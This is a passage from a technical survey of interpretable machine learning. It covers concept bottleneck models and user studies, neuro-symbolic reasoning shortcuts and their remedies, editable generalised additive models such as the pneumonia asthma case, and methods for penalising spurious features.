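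This happens when both steps of the model are linear. Suppose an image network summarises a photograph as two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The first concept value is $a + b$ and the second is $a - b$. Half their sum is $a$ and half their difference is $b$, so the predictor can recover everything the image network found, whatever names the concepts have. In general, if $h$ is the summary and $W_c$ and $W_f$ are the two sets of weights, then

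$$W_f W_c h = W h$$

for a single set of weights $W$, and the concepts have no effect except to limit how much information gets through. With thousands of concepts, this limit hardly matters.

Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step to the encoder, after which irrelevant concepts reduced accuracy by about 25 points. This is a clear improvement, since accuracy should fall when the concepts are irrelevant, but accuracy was still roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. Even when a model's concept names are sensible, much of its accuracy could therefore come from something other than what the names mean.

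They also propose checking a concept list before training by measuring whether each photograph matches a few concepts strongly or all of them about equally. Their measure is entropy, which is lower when the matches are more selective. On the dataset with 100 classes, entropy was 3.66 for sensible concepts and 4.50 for concepts from Roman law. On CUB the values were much closer, at 4.31 and 4.49, so the check may be less useful when the classes look alike.

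Even sensible concepts can have unreliable labels. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of emails whose concept labels came from language models. When two of the researchers independently labelled the emails, they agreed on only 74% of the labels, compared with 90% for photographs of birds. There may be no clear answer to whether an email has an "operational tone". The encoder also detected rare concepts poorly, finding only 7% of the emails labelled as encouraging the recipient to open an attachment.

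### Two experiments with people

Bogani and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions with a concept bottleneck model in two experiments with participants recruited online. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, a fairly familiar task with vague concepts. In the other, 342 people classified photographs as Savannah or Le Conte's sparrows, an unfamiliar task with concepts that are easier to see, such as a striped chest.

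Each participant judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The researchers chose items on which the model was right eight times out of ten, so anyone who always followed it would score 80%. Some participants had no support, and some saw only the model's label. Others also saw its six concepts, each marked as detected or not. The rest could also change a concept by clicking on it and see whether the label changed.

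The instructions warned that two items with the same detected concepts could get different labels, because the model also used how strongly it detected each concept. This resembles the problem with the values 0.9 and 0.6, but the researchers trained the encoder and predictor independently, so training did not reward the encoder for putting extra information about the label in its values.

These are the percentages of items that participants classified correctly:

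| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In the email experiment, all three kinds of support improved people's accuracy significantly compared with no support. In the bird experiment, both versions with concepts did, but the label alone did not. However, direct comparisons between showing concepts and showing only the label revealed no significant difference in either experiment. The experiments therefore show that the model helped people, but it is unclear whether displaying its concepts added anything overall.

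The one exception was emails that the model got wrong, where participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Concepts may help people notice a model's mistakes. But the group with editable concepts did not differ significantly from the label-only group on these emails, and the bird experiment found no such difference.

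The groups in the bird experiment were also not perfectly comparable. The researchers excluded 209 of 551 people, mostly for failing attention checks, and two-thirds of those failures were in the group without support. To even out the numbers, they assigned the last 151 people to particular groups instead of at random. The results were the same for the first 400 people, who were assigned at random, but that comparison doesn't correct for the uneven exclusions. If the people who remained in the unsupported group were unusually careful, the experiment would understate how much the model helps.

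#### What the editors did

Participants mostly used the editing feature as intended. On the birds, they changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. On the emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Most of the model's concept errors stayed uncorrected, so the partial corrections that Verghese and colleagues studied are probably typical.

Wrong concepts may also make people trust a model less. Bogani and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of the bird items that the model had labelled correctly. As the number of wrong concepts rose, people who couldn't edit them seemed to reject the correct label more often, while people who could edit them did not. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but neither group's trend was clear on its own.

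About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 on the emails and 30 of 86 on the birds). When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86% on the birds, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). This is the main evidence that interacting with the concepts helps.

But this comparison is no longer randomised. People who edit concepts may be more careful in general, and the label group still included its less careful members. Participants also chose when to edit, so the same problem affects the finding that they were right on 88% of the birds for which they edited a concept and 79% of the others.

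Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have contributed to the result. They doubt that it explains all of it, because excluding the non-editors did not produce a comparable improvement on the emails. Their tables weaken this argument. When they excluded non-editors, the odds of a correct answer with editable concepts, relative to people without support, rose from 1.98 to 2.69 on the birds and from 1.65 to 2.04 on the emails. The increase was smaller on the emails, but both increases are consistent with editors simply being more careful. An experiment that required a randomly chosen group to review every concept before answering could separate the effect of editing from differences between people who choose to edit and those who don't.

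## Logical rules joined to neural networks

A concept bottleneck model learns from data how to get from concepts to a label, but sometimes people already know that step, such as the rule that cars must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A *neuro-symbolic predictor* recognises the concepts with a neural network, then applies written rules to work out the label. The training examples usually include the correct label but not the correct concepts, so the network has to learn what a pedestrian looks like from whether the car should have stopped.

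### From concept probabilities to a label

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a simplified driving task in which the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. Suppose that for one photograph the network gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If it treats the two as independent, there are four cases:

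| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.18 | Stop |
| Yes | No | 0.72 | Stop |
| No | Yes | 0.02 | Stop |
| No | No | 0.08 | Go |

The probability of "stop" is the sum of the first three rows, 0.92. In general,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \text{ satisfies } K\}\; p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $c$ is one complete assignment of values to the concepts, $y$ is a label and $K$ is the set of rules. The term $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. (If the rules allow several labels for the same concepts, the results also have to be rescaled to add up to 1.)

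Training adjusts the network to make the correct label more probable. The number of rows doubles with each yes-or-no concept, so 20 concepts give more than a million rows. DeepProbLog, the best-known system of this kind, is a programming language that converts the rules into a circuit, which can often compute the sum without going through every row.

### Reasoning through the rules or penalising violations

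DeepProbLog uses the rules for every prediction. The *semantic loss* uses them only during training. A network predicts both the concepts and the label, and training adds this penalty:

$$-\log \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \text{ satisfies } K\}\; p(c \mid x)$$

For the photograph above, the penalty is 0.08 if the correct label is "stop" and 2.53 if it is "go". Developers can discard the rules after training, which saves memory, but then nothing prevents the network from predicting both a red light and "go".

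*Logic Tensor Networks* also turn the rules into a penalty, but use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Fuzzy logic avoids the long sum, but two rules that mean the same thing can get different scores. In one common version, "A or B" has the value $a + b - ab$. If "red light" has the value 0.9, then "red light or red light" has the value 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99. At prediction time, a Logic Tensor Network takes the most probable concept values and picks the label that best fits the rules. Marconato and colleagues note that the result can still break the rules if those concept values already do.

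A network can also satisfy a rule without learning anything from it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a digit classifier that gets no labelled examples of 6. Instead, it gets the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule perfectly by never classifying an upside-down picture as a 9.

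Reasoning through the rules helps with explanation because anyone can check how given concept values lead to the label. If the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, a reader can apply the rule and get "stop". Training can't change the rules, and a label that violates them gets a probability of exactly zero.

The words "for given concept values" matter because DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of many cases. Suppose the network gives a red light and a pedestrian a probability of 0.4 each. The most probable single case is that neither is present (0.36), but the probability of "stop" is 0.64. The explanation has to include these probabilities, because the most probable concept values alone would give the reader "no red light, no pedestrian, stop", which doesn't follow from the rule.

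The more serious limit is that a neuro-symbolic predictor applies its rules to concept values supplied by a neural network, which may get them wrong. MYCIN could also show the rules it had used, but doctors typed in the facts about the patient. An engineer may be able to prove that a car always stops when the output named "pedestrian" is on, but the proof applies to pedestrians only if that output detects them.

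### Right labels from wrong concepts

Suppose a model sees two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether they differ. The rule is $y = c_1 \text{ XOR } c_2$, which gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 produces these results:

| Digits in the picture | Digits the network reports | Label from the rule | Correct label |
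|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the labels are correct even though every concept is wrong. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still satisfies the rules and gives the right labels. More data of the same kind won't help, because the table already contains every possible input, and measuring label accuracy won't reveal the problem. Unlike leakage, which adds information to a concept's value, a shortcut gives the concept the wrong meaning.

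In the driving task, the network can confuse pedestrians with red lights, because the car has to stop for both. The car still stops correctly when the network classifies a pedestrian as a red light. Marconato and colleagues imagine using the same network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency. If the network made the same mistake during an emergency, the ambulance would drive at the pedestrian.

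How often this happens depends heavily on the task. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested DeepProbLog on a restricted set of handwritten digit pairs, each labelled only with the sum of its digits. DeepProbLog identified 8% of the digits correctly, slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing.

In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) found far fewer errors on other arithmetic tasks. Across ten training runs per task, the models misread digits without changing the label 94 times, always when the correct product was 0. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so the label doesn't train the network to read the other one correctly. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, the errors occurred with 7 instead. About two-thirds of the errors could have come from ordinary misreadings that happened not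 to change the label. Twelve other ambiguous cases produced no such errors, so a rule that permits a shortcut doesn't always lead to one.

### What makes shortcuts possible

Let $g$ be the true concept values, $\alpha(g)$ the values the network reports for them, and $\beta$ the function that applies the rules. Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts in which the network always reports the same values for the same $g$:

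$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} \; - \; 1$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of mappings that the network can learn, and the 1 subtracted at the end accounts for the correct mapping. In the XOR task, a network that processes both digits together could learn any of 256 mappings. Sixteen of them give the right labels, so there are 15 shortcuts. If the network has to process each digit separately, the only remaining shortcut is the inversion.

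The number of shortcuts also depends on the rules. With two yes-or-no concepts, the rule $y = 2c_1 + c_2$ allows no shortcuts, because each of the four combinations has its own label. The rule "$c_1$ or $c_2$" gives three combinations the same label, so a network can confuse them and still predict the correct label.

The choice of training examples also affects whether a network can learn shortcuts. Suppose a network reads digits one at a time and has been trained only on the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because the first fixes the meaning of 5 and the meanings of the other digits then follow from the remaining sums.

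The training objective also matters because it can reward more than correct labels. For example, it can penalise a network for giving two different-looking digits the same label.

### When a task is free of shortcuts

If the count is zero, a model that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts, at least for the kinds of input it was trained on. This theorem assumes unlimited, error-free data, inputs that determine the concepts, and concepts that determine the label. It also requires that the model can't be fully confident in a label while splitting its probability between concept values that lead to different labels. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss meet this last condition.

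Marconato and colleagues also describe an easier test, due to Wang and colleagues, for tasks in which one network processes several similar items separately. The test uses the same item for every input to the rule and checks that different items produce different labels. Adding two digits passes, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are all different. XOR fails, because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. If a task with two items passes, the concept error is at most proportional to the square root of the label error, so a small label error can still leave a noticeably larger concept error.

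For rules in general, there is probably no such easy test. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, even for an analyst who knows the intended meanings. A single example, which can be checked quickly, proves that a task has shortcuts, but proving that it has none may require ruling out every alternative, and no known method does this quickly for every set of rules. Counting the shortcuts is harder still (#P-complete), and choosing the smallest set of extra facts that would remove them is NP-hard.

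They also showed that testing swaps between two concepts is not enough to establish that the rules fix the concepts' meanings, because other rearrangements may still satisfy the rules. For example, suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each is one more than the symbol before it, with 0 following 2. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all obey the rule, although swapping any two values breaks it.

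These are worst-case results, and a search of eight standard tasks took about half a second or less for each. Some of the results were:

| Task | Shortcuts found | Shortcuts if each output must have a different meaning | Concept values the repair method had to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of even and odd digits | 35 | 1 | 2 |
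| Patterns of coloured shapes | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |

The search stopped at 10,000. For the last two tasks, Takemura and colleagues used only a few artificial examples, so a full training set could allow fewer shortcuts. Xu also points out that requiring a different meaning for each output makes little sense for driving, where 20 separate detectors all answer yes or no. Still, the table suggests that success on digit tasks is a poor predictor of success on driving tasks.

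### What the remedies cost and achieve

The easiest remedy is to improve the rule. For example, developers could add that red and green lights are never on together, which helps the model distinguish red lights from pedestrians if pedestrians sometimes appear next to green lights. But they cannot improve the rule for addition in this way.

Training on *several tasks at once* requires labels for each task, and the tasks have to complement each other. If the network in the earlier example, with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, must also learn whether the first digit is larger, it can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. If it must learn the product instead, it can still swap 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, because neither swap changes the sum or the product. Marconato and colleagues propose adding the product and say that this leaves only the correct reading, which is not true for these two examples.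 Adding both the product and the comparison would leave only the correct reading.

*Reconstruction* needs no extra labels. It requires the network to redraw the picture from its concepts, so a network that labels both 2 and 5 as "4" will redraw them badly. It does not prevent the XOR inversion, because a network can redraw a 0 just as well from a concept labelled "1". Redrawing a street scene is also much harder than redrawing a digit.

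*Concept labels* address the problem directly, but in the worst case people have to label every combination of concepts. *Prototypes* are a way to get more out of a few labels. The network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the prototype for "4" is the average list for the labelled pictures of 4. The closer a new picture is to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d_c^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-d_{c'}^2}}$$

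Here $d_c$ is the distance to the prototype for concept $c$. With only two prototypes, at squared distances of 1 and 3, the nearer concept gets a probability of 88%. This works if pictures of the same concept end up close together.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several remedies on the sums of even and odd digits. They measured concept quality with the F1 score, which combines the share of a concept's examples that the model finds with the share of its detections that are right. A perfect score is 1.

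| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Reward for using all concepts evenly | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| The previous three together | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Pretraining on one labelled picture per digit, plus altered copies | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
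| Prototypes from one labelled picture per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Prototypes did well with all three systems and needed only ten labelled pictures. Pretraining is the most informative comparison because it also started from one labelled picture per digit. On a task with coloured shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's score from 0.25 to 0.94, but pretraining alone raised it to 0.91, so most of the gain came from having labels. The score with prototypes fell to 0.42 when two of the concepts had no labelled example.

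The results on real driving images were much weaker. With 126 labelled images, prototypes raised the F1 score from 0.08 to 0.16, and the spread between runs was about as large as the score. Andolfi and Giunchiglia count this as a success because the score doubled and the network merged far fewer concepts. I wouldn't rely on explanations from a model with a score of 0.16.

Takemura and Inoue report fewer shortcuts when each network output corresponds to exactly one statement in the rules. But in their addition example, the rules require a pair that adds up to 5 to be a 2 followed by a 3. This is close to labelling the digits, so part of the improvement may come from the extra information in the rules.

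### Models that report their uncertainty

If developers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to make the model uncertain about the concepts it affects. *bears*, a method that Marconato and colleagues review, trains several networks to fit the labels but disagree as much as possible about the concepts. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might classify red lights as pedestrians, while all of them recognise green lights. Averaging their outputs then gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights, and high confidence for green lights. Five to ten networks are usually enough, though training them still takes several times as much computation as training one.

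A single network can do this only if it represents how concepts vary together. For a picture of a 1 followed by a 0, the XOR labels don't distinguish the reading (1, 0) from (0, 1), so each should get a probability of one half. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) states the general goal that a model should give equal probability to concept values that the data don't distinguish. But a network that treats the digits as independent would have to give each digit a 50% chance of being 1, so it would also give (0, 0) and (1, 1) a quarter each and get the label wrong half the time. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this by filling in the concepts one after another. Marconato and colleagues report that it matches or beats bears in how well its confidence tracks its accuracy.

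People can use the model's uncertainty to choose which concepts to label, although uncertainty doesn't correct the concepts. It also makes the explanation more accurate. For the driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights, it is true to say that the model stops because of one or the other, but that it can't distinguish which.

### Whether the rules help a lay reader

Most people can follow the derivation "there is a red light, cars must stop at red lights, so the car stops", but that doesn't tell them whether there is a red light. A passenger can look through the windscreen and see a pedestrian instead, which exposes the shortcut immediately. A patient who reads "bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, therefore severe arthritis" can check the derivation just as easily but can't check the x-ray, whereas a radiologist could check both.

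Lay users sometimes know the relevant facts better than anyone. Suppose a lender refuses applicants who gamble heavily or have irregular incomes, and uses a network to detect these two concepts in bank statements. If the network confuses them, the lender may tell Ana, whose income is irregular, that it refused her for gambling. She knows that she doesn't gamble and can say so, but she couldn't have corrected a list of network weights. If the lender only changes "gambling" to "no", however, it will approve her under the rule, even though its policy was to refuse applicants with irregular incomes. The same kind of correction would be dangerous in the car, which would go if a passenger changed "red light" to "no" and forgot to add the pedestrian.

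People may not check the concepts even when they can see the input. In the bird experiment by Bogani and colleagues, participants could compare each concept with the photograph but changed only a third of the wrong ones. A valid derivation might make people less careful, because every step they can follow is correct. For readers who can't examine the input, the lender or hospital would have to test the concepts against labelled cases and publish each concept's error rate alongside the rules.

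## Readable models and corrections by domain experts

A doctor who corrects a concept fixes one prediction, but the model may make the same mistake with the next patient. Preventing that requires changing the model. Doctors can do this directly if they can read the part that is wrong. Otherwise, they can criticise the model's explanations, and a training procedure can use the criticism to update the weights.

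### One curve per feature

A *generalised additive model* (GAM) has one curve for each feature and adds up their heights:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, and $g$ converts the expected outcome into a score that the curves can add to. For a risk $p$, the usual score is the log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The lender's formula is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line.

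Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A reader can work out a prediction by adding scores from the model's graphs. The average risk of about 10% corresponds to a score of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. For an 86-year-old with such a fever whose other features add up to zero, the total is at least about −0.85, a risk of about 30% or more.

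Separate curves can't represent some effects. In these data, risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. A GA²M is a GAM with extra terms $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for selected pairs of features, each of which can be drawn as a heat map. Caruana and colleagues had 46 features and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so their model had 56 graphs. They built each graph by adding up many small decision trees that used only that feature or pair. A reader would learn little from a single tree, but can read the curve or heat map that the trees produce together.

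### The asthma term

Lipton's example of the asthma patients comes from these data, which were collected in a mid-1990s US project to identify low-risk pneumonia patients whom doctors could treat at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, but a less accurate method produced readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

The project's researchers assumed that the networks had picked up the same pattern. They could have dealt with it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they had no way to find out what else was wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually careful treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead, in which the curve for each variable is a straight line.

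Two decades later, the GA²M had the same pattern, with asthma lowering the score. The graph shows that asthma patients died less often than otherwise similar patients, but not why. To see the danger, a reader had to know that doctors consider asthma patients with pneumonia to be at very high risk and often admit them to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that these patients tend to seek help sooner.

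A history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also lowered the score. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* points out that the rule learner of the 1990s had found no rule about chest pain, so nobody noticed that problem at the time. In each case a reader could spot the problem because the condition lowered the score when one would expect it to raise it. If careful treatment had halved the apparent danger of some disease without reversing it, the graph would have looked reasonable, and a doctor would probably have approved it.

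### Editing and constraining the curves

Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could either remove the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Removing a term leaves the average score unchanged, because each term averages zero over the training data. If the term is redrawn, the expert has to supply the new value, because the records contain too few asthma patients who went without the extra care to estimate it.

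Accuracy on old records doesn't show whether the edit is right. Asthma patients in those records did die less often, so the repaired model will probably predict their deaths less well. Caruana (2022) accepts that the original model is good for a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under usual care. The original model needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide on treatment.

Editing the curve differs from dropping asthma from the data and retraining. After retraining, other features, such as wheezing, could take over part of asthma's effect, and the error would be harder to see.

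Doctors need software to make such edits. GAM Changer (2022), which Wang and colleagues developed with physicians, lets users reshape part of a curve on screen. The physicians began using it to examine and repair models of pneumonia and sepsis risk. The tool's formal evaluation involved seven data scientists, so it shows little about how well clinicians edit models.

A *monotonicity constraint* is a more limited intervention that prevents a curve from falling (or rising). In the pneumonia model, risk seemed to drop above the age of 100, but very few patients were that old. Caruana removed the drop by requiring that the curve never fall with age. In the stroke example, a constraint would give the same predictions as a large penalty, without anyone choosing a penalty weight.

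The expert still has to be right about the direction. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop after 100 was probably noise, but they mention that people who live that long may have protective genes. For heart rate, a constraint in either direction would be wrong, because very slow and very fast rates are both dangerous. Constraining one curve is also not enough if the feature also appears in a pairwise term. For example, if the age curve rises by 0.2 between 70 and 80, but the term for age and cancer falls by 0.3 over the same range for patients with cancer, their score falls by 0.1 even though the age curve obeys the constraint.

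### Curves that mislead

Suppose two blood tests always give the same result, $x$, and the risk score should rise by 2 for each unit of $x$. These three models make identical predictions:

| Model | Slope of the first curve | Slope of the second curve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −3 |

A doctor who reads model C will conclude that a high result on the second test is a good sign. If the doctor then tries to repair the model by deleting that test's curve, the score will rise by 5 per unit instead of 2, and the predictions will be far too high for patients with high results. The asthma repair could go wrong in the same way if another term partly offset the asthma term.

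Statisticians call this problem *concurvity*. It occurs when a combination of the other features' curves can approximate the curve for one feature, even if no two features are identical. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated data in which the outcome depended directly on three features, one of which was roughly the square of a fourth. A model that used the right three had a typical error of 0.528. When the fourth feature replaced the one derived from it, the error was 0.539. Random noise alone accounted for 0.5, so accuracy hardly distinguished the two explanations.

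Some researchers add a penalty for correlation between the curves' outputs during training. Zhang and colleagues found that this made the outputs less correlated, but they still depended on each other in a nonlinear way. When two features are identical, the penalty makes the model use only one, chosen arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues would rather give experts several equally accurate models to compare. An expert who saw models A, B and C together would at least know not to trust the second curve.

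Curves can also have detailed shapes where there are no data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, but the model still drew a curve there. This odd curve led Caruana and colleagues to discover how the hospital data recorded normal rates, and they recommend showing the number of patients at each value.

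The effects of feature pairs are harder to read than those of single features. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the heat maps in common GA²Ms are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge, and restricts each pair's effect to one smooth, asymmetric bump. On six datasets, the restricted model's accuracy was comparable to that of standard GAMs and approached that of GA²Ms.

### Accuracy compared with black boxes

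On the pneumonia data, using a readable model did not make predictions worse. Caruana and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The GA²M scored 0.858, a random forest 0.846 and another tree ensemble 0.849. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the GA²M tied with the best black box at 0.783. The GA²M for this task had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read, so a doctor would look at the terms that contribute most for a particular patient.

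Much larger comparisons now exist. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a regularly updated benchmark of 51 datasets, which ranks methods by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. A lead of 400 points means that a method should do better on about 91% of datasets. The results that *TabAbax* (2026) reported in November cover 99 methods. They include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GA²M built from trees like Caruana's:

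| Method (best version) | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a network pretrained on other tables | 1957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, an ensemble of trees | 1411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98%. The gap between LightGBM and the EBM is wider for predicting quantities than for predicting categories. Rudin's claim that readable models usually predict about as well as other models was easier to defend when tree ensembles were the main alternative, though it can still hold for a given dataset.

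Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, obtained a better result with a GA²M made of smooth curves. On 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. They also removed a region from the training data and tested the models on that region. On average across 22 datasets, the GA²M's $R^2$ (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's. Two datasets account for more than half of the total difference, but the GA²M had the smaller fall on 18 of the 22. This GA²M is less readable than most because it includes every pair of features, which means 190 heat maps for 20 features.

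*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) argues for keeping the black box. In its experiments, a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM 0.900, so the black box's shortfall from a perfect score was 17% smaller. A predictor built only from explanations of the black box was almost as accurate as the black box itself, and the study concludes that explanations lose little of what a GAM would have shown. However, a doctor who finds the asthma pattern in an explanation can't remove it from the black box by editing the explanation, whereas a GAM can be edited directly.

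### Symbolic regression

A GAM can be read as a set of graphs. *Symbolic regression* aims for an even shorter description by searching for a formula that fits the data. A common version imitates evolution. The computer generates random formulas from building blocks such as addition, multiplication and powers. It keeps those that are both short and accurate, alters and recombines them, and repeats this many times. The result is usually a list of the best formula found at each length.

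For example, let $a$ be a planet's distance from the Sun divided by the Earth's, and $T$ the time it takes to orbit the Sun, in years. Jupiter has $a = 5.2$ and $T = 11.9$. The formula $T = a$ gives 5.2 years and $T = a^2$ gives 27. Kepler's third law, $T = a^{1.5}$, gives 11.9 and also works for the other planets.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of movements of the Sun, the planets and the large moons, then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the forces the network had learned. The formula was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. The network inferred the masses, but the researchers built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the requirement that the physics be the same in every place and direction. They could also compare their formula with a law that physicists already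 knew.

Someone looking for an unknown law needs other checks. The formula should predict new data, preferably outside the range used to find it, and do clearly better than other formulas of similar length. Its units should be consistent, and it should reappear when the search is repeated on different samples. The data must also include the right variables. Kepler's formula is nearly exact for the planets, but for Jupiter's moon Io it gives an orbital period of 1.3 hours instead of 42. The formula omits the mass of the central body, whose effect is not visible in the planets' data because they all orbit the Sun.

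### Penalising the wrong reasons

With a neural network, an expert has no curve or formula to edit. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons: Training Differentiable Models by Constraining their Explanations*, let the expert mark features that should not matter and then trained the network to respond less to them. Their method minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

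- The first part is the ordinary prediction error. For example $n$, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
- In the second part, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert has marked feature $d$ as irrelevant for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that feature. A response of 0.2 to a marked feature adds $0.04\lambda_1$, while an unmarked feature adds nothing.
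- The last part discourages large weights $\theta_i$.

The method is a knowledge penalty like the one for stroke risk, except that the knowledge is about the reasons for the model's predictions. It doesn't train the network to respond more to relevant features, because a confident prediction should hardly change when any feature changes slightly.

To test it, Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a corner of each picture in a collection of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. A network trained with the squares marked as irrelevant got about 96% of the test pictures right, as did one trained on pictures without squares.

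Developers normally choose $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data, but those data usually contain the same misleading clue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two parts are about the same size.

### Predict, explain, correct, retrain

An expert can't mark a misleading clue that nobody has noticed. Teso and Kersting (2019) therefore proposed *explanatory interactive learning*, in which the model shows its explanations as it learns. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe the loop:

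1. The model picks an example and predicts its label.
2. An explanation method such as LIME shows which parts of the example mattered.
3. The expert corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation isn't, the expert marks the parts that shouldn't have mattered.
4. The computer turns the marks into new training data or a penalty, and the model trains again.

In Teso and Kersting's version, the new data are copies of the example with the marked part changed and the label kept. The network that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark, for instance, would get copies of the pictures with the watermark replaced. Any type of model can learn from such copies, whereas the penalty of Ross and colleagues works only for models with gradients. Teso and Kersting tested the method on pictures of clothing with misleading corner patches, using a program that made no mistakes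 in place of the expert. One copy per picture raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%, the same as the penalty.

#### The sugar beet experiment

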